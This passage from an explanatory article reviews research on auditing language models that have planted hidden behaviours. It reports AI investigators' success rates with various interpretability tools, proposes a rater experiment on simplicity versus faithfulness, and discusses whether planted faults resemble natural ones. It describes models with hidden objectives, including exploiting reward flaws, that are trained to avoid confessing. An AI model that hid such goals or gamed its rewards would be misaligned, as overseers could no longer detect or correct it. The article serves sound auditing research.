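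People can audit such models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers rewarded it. But human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

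The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings of text for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that use the model's activations helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training were the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all the tools.

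In some of the failures, the investigator chose a familiar explanation over the true one. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, a well-known fault in language models. Another tool pushed models toward honesty, but they often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator pursued these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

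The investigator was a language model, so this is not evidence about human readers. The scoring is also generous, because a run with one correct guess and nine plausible false ones counts as a complete success. An auditor given that list would still have to decide which guess to believe.

### Measuring the preference for simplicity

Researchers could use models whose workings are known to measure directly how much faithfulness raters give up for simplicity. One design would use two versions of the loan model. Model 1 refuses only people with low incomes, while Model 2 also refuses people who have recently moved. Raters would see either explanation A (low income only) or explanation B (low income or a recent move).

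| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | Faithful | Leaves out 100 refusals |
| Explanation B | Predicts 100 refusals that don't happen | Faithful |

Each explanation is faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other, so its wording can't account for a difference between the two. The errors are also the same size, since A is wrong about Model 2 for 100 of the 1,000 applicants and B is wrong about Model 1 for the same 100.

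Each rater would see one explanation and a sample of decisions from one model, without knowing whether they matched. The rater would score the explanation from 1 to 7 and then predict 20 more decisions, half of them about the disputed applicants. The researcher would fit the ratings to

rating = a + s × simple + f × faithful + i × simple × faithful

where "simple" is 1 for A and 0 for B, and "faithful" is 1 if the explanation fits the model and 0 if it doesn't. The number *s* measures what simplicity adds, *f* measures what faithfulness adds, and *i* captures any extra effect of having both.

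Suppose the average ratings were 5.6 for A and 4.6 for B with Model 1, and 5.2 for A and 5.0 for B with Model 2. Then *s* is 0.6, *f* is 0.4 and *i* is 0. Faithfulness here means agreeing with 100% of decisions instead of 90%, so simplicity is worth as much to these raters as

10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15 percentage points of agreement

This figure assumes that each point of agreement is worth the same, so the experiment should include explanations with other error rates.

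These raters reasonably prefer A for Model 1, where it is both shorter and correct, but they also prefer it for Model 2, where it is false and the other explanation is true. The predictions would reveal this error, because anyone who relied on A would wrongly predict Model 2's decisions on the disputed applicants.

Two further variations would make the results easier to interpret. Some raters should see a sample with no disputed applicants. They would have no evidence to tell A from B, so *f* should be close to zero for them. The rule's second condition should also vary, because a recent move is an unexpected reason as well as an extra one. If raters accepted "low income or large debts" more readily than "low income or a recent move", part of the apparent preference for simplicity would be a preference for explanations that fit what they already believe.

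None of the studies above used this design, though another study may have. Baer and colleagues varied only the correctness of explanations, and Winikoff varied only their length.

Suitable networks already exist. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses 80 language models that decide whether to buy a car by following a hidden decision tree. The trees have one to four levels, so an experimenter could vary the complexity of both the true rule and the explanation.

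### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

A planted mechanism may be simpler than anything a model learns by itself. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link, so real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about hidden behaviors added through brief extra training, which changes only a small and readable part of a model. Tests on such models would favor tools that give simple answers. If every loan model in a benchmark were like Model 1, a tool that always named a single reason could get full marks, and nobody would discover that it misses second reasons.

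A benchmark can also favor a tool that resembles the model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and tested how well two tools could recover the direction that each neuron writes into the activations. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time, so each neuron had to specialize. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. But the transcoder also had 8,192 units with eight active at a time, and it computed its output in almost the same way as the layer, so its advantage could be smaller in a model with a different structure.

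Gupta and colleagues reply that failing an easy test is still informative, even if passing one isn't, because a method that can't find the circuit in a small, clean network is unlikely to find one in a large model. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a planted model is easier in every respect. The small gradients in their own networks may have made the task harder for some methods.

A second reason for doubt, from Wang and colleagues, is that the training that planted the decision trees had damaged the models, which kept only 86% of the original model's conversation score. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models mostly recovered. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, also tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. This is a correlation, but it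 suggests that some tools have failed on planted models partly because the models were damaged.

Results with planted behaviors may also fail to carry over to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* looked for odd behavior in models' responses to real users and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a code function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters. These experiments provide a known answer, at least about which edits matter, without planting a behavior.

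The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Sparse autoencoders, NLAs and activation oracles (which answer questions about activations) had helped in audits of planted behaviors, but they did not improve Claude's predictions. Their output usually included both the edited detail and the behavior, but NLA descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

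This suggests that transfer may fail but doesn't prove it, because the task changed along with the models. An auditor of a planted behavior has to discover what is unusual about a model, but Opus already had the conversation and a specific question about it, so the tools had less to add.

### Tools tuned to the test

Once a benchmark is public, developers can adjust their tools until they do well on it, so Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set. For the sentences about Mary and John, this set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public version. This catches methods that have memorized particular words, but not methods that work only on this kind of sentence.

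Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. One of the 12, a model that opposes AI regulation, also provides their main example of a sparse autoencoder helping. The investigator identified the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it. The researchers had adjusted the tool on the same model, so the example probably overstates how much the tool helps.

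They recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a real fault. The designer of the loan experiment could take the same precaution by keeping some of the planted rules secret until the tools were final, and making sure that some of the secret rules had one condition and others had several.
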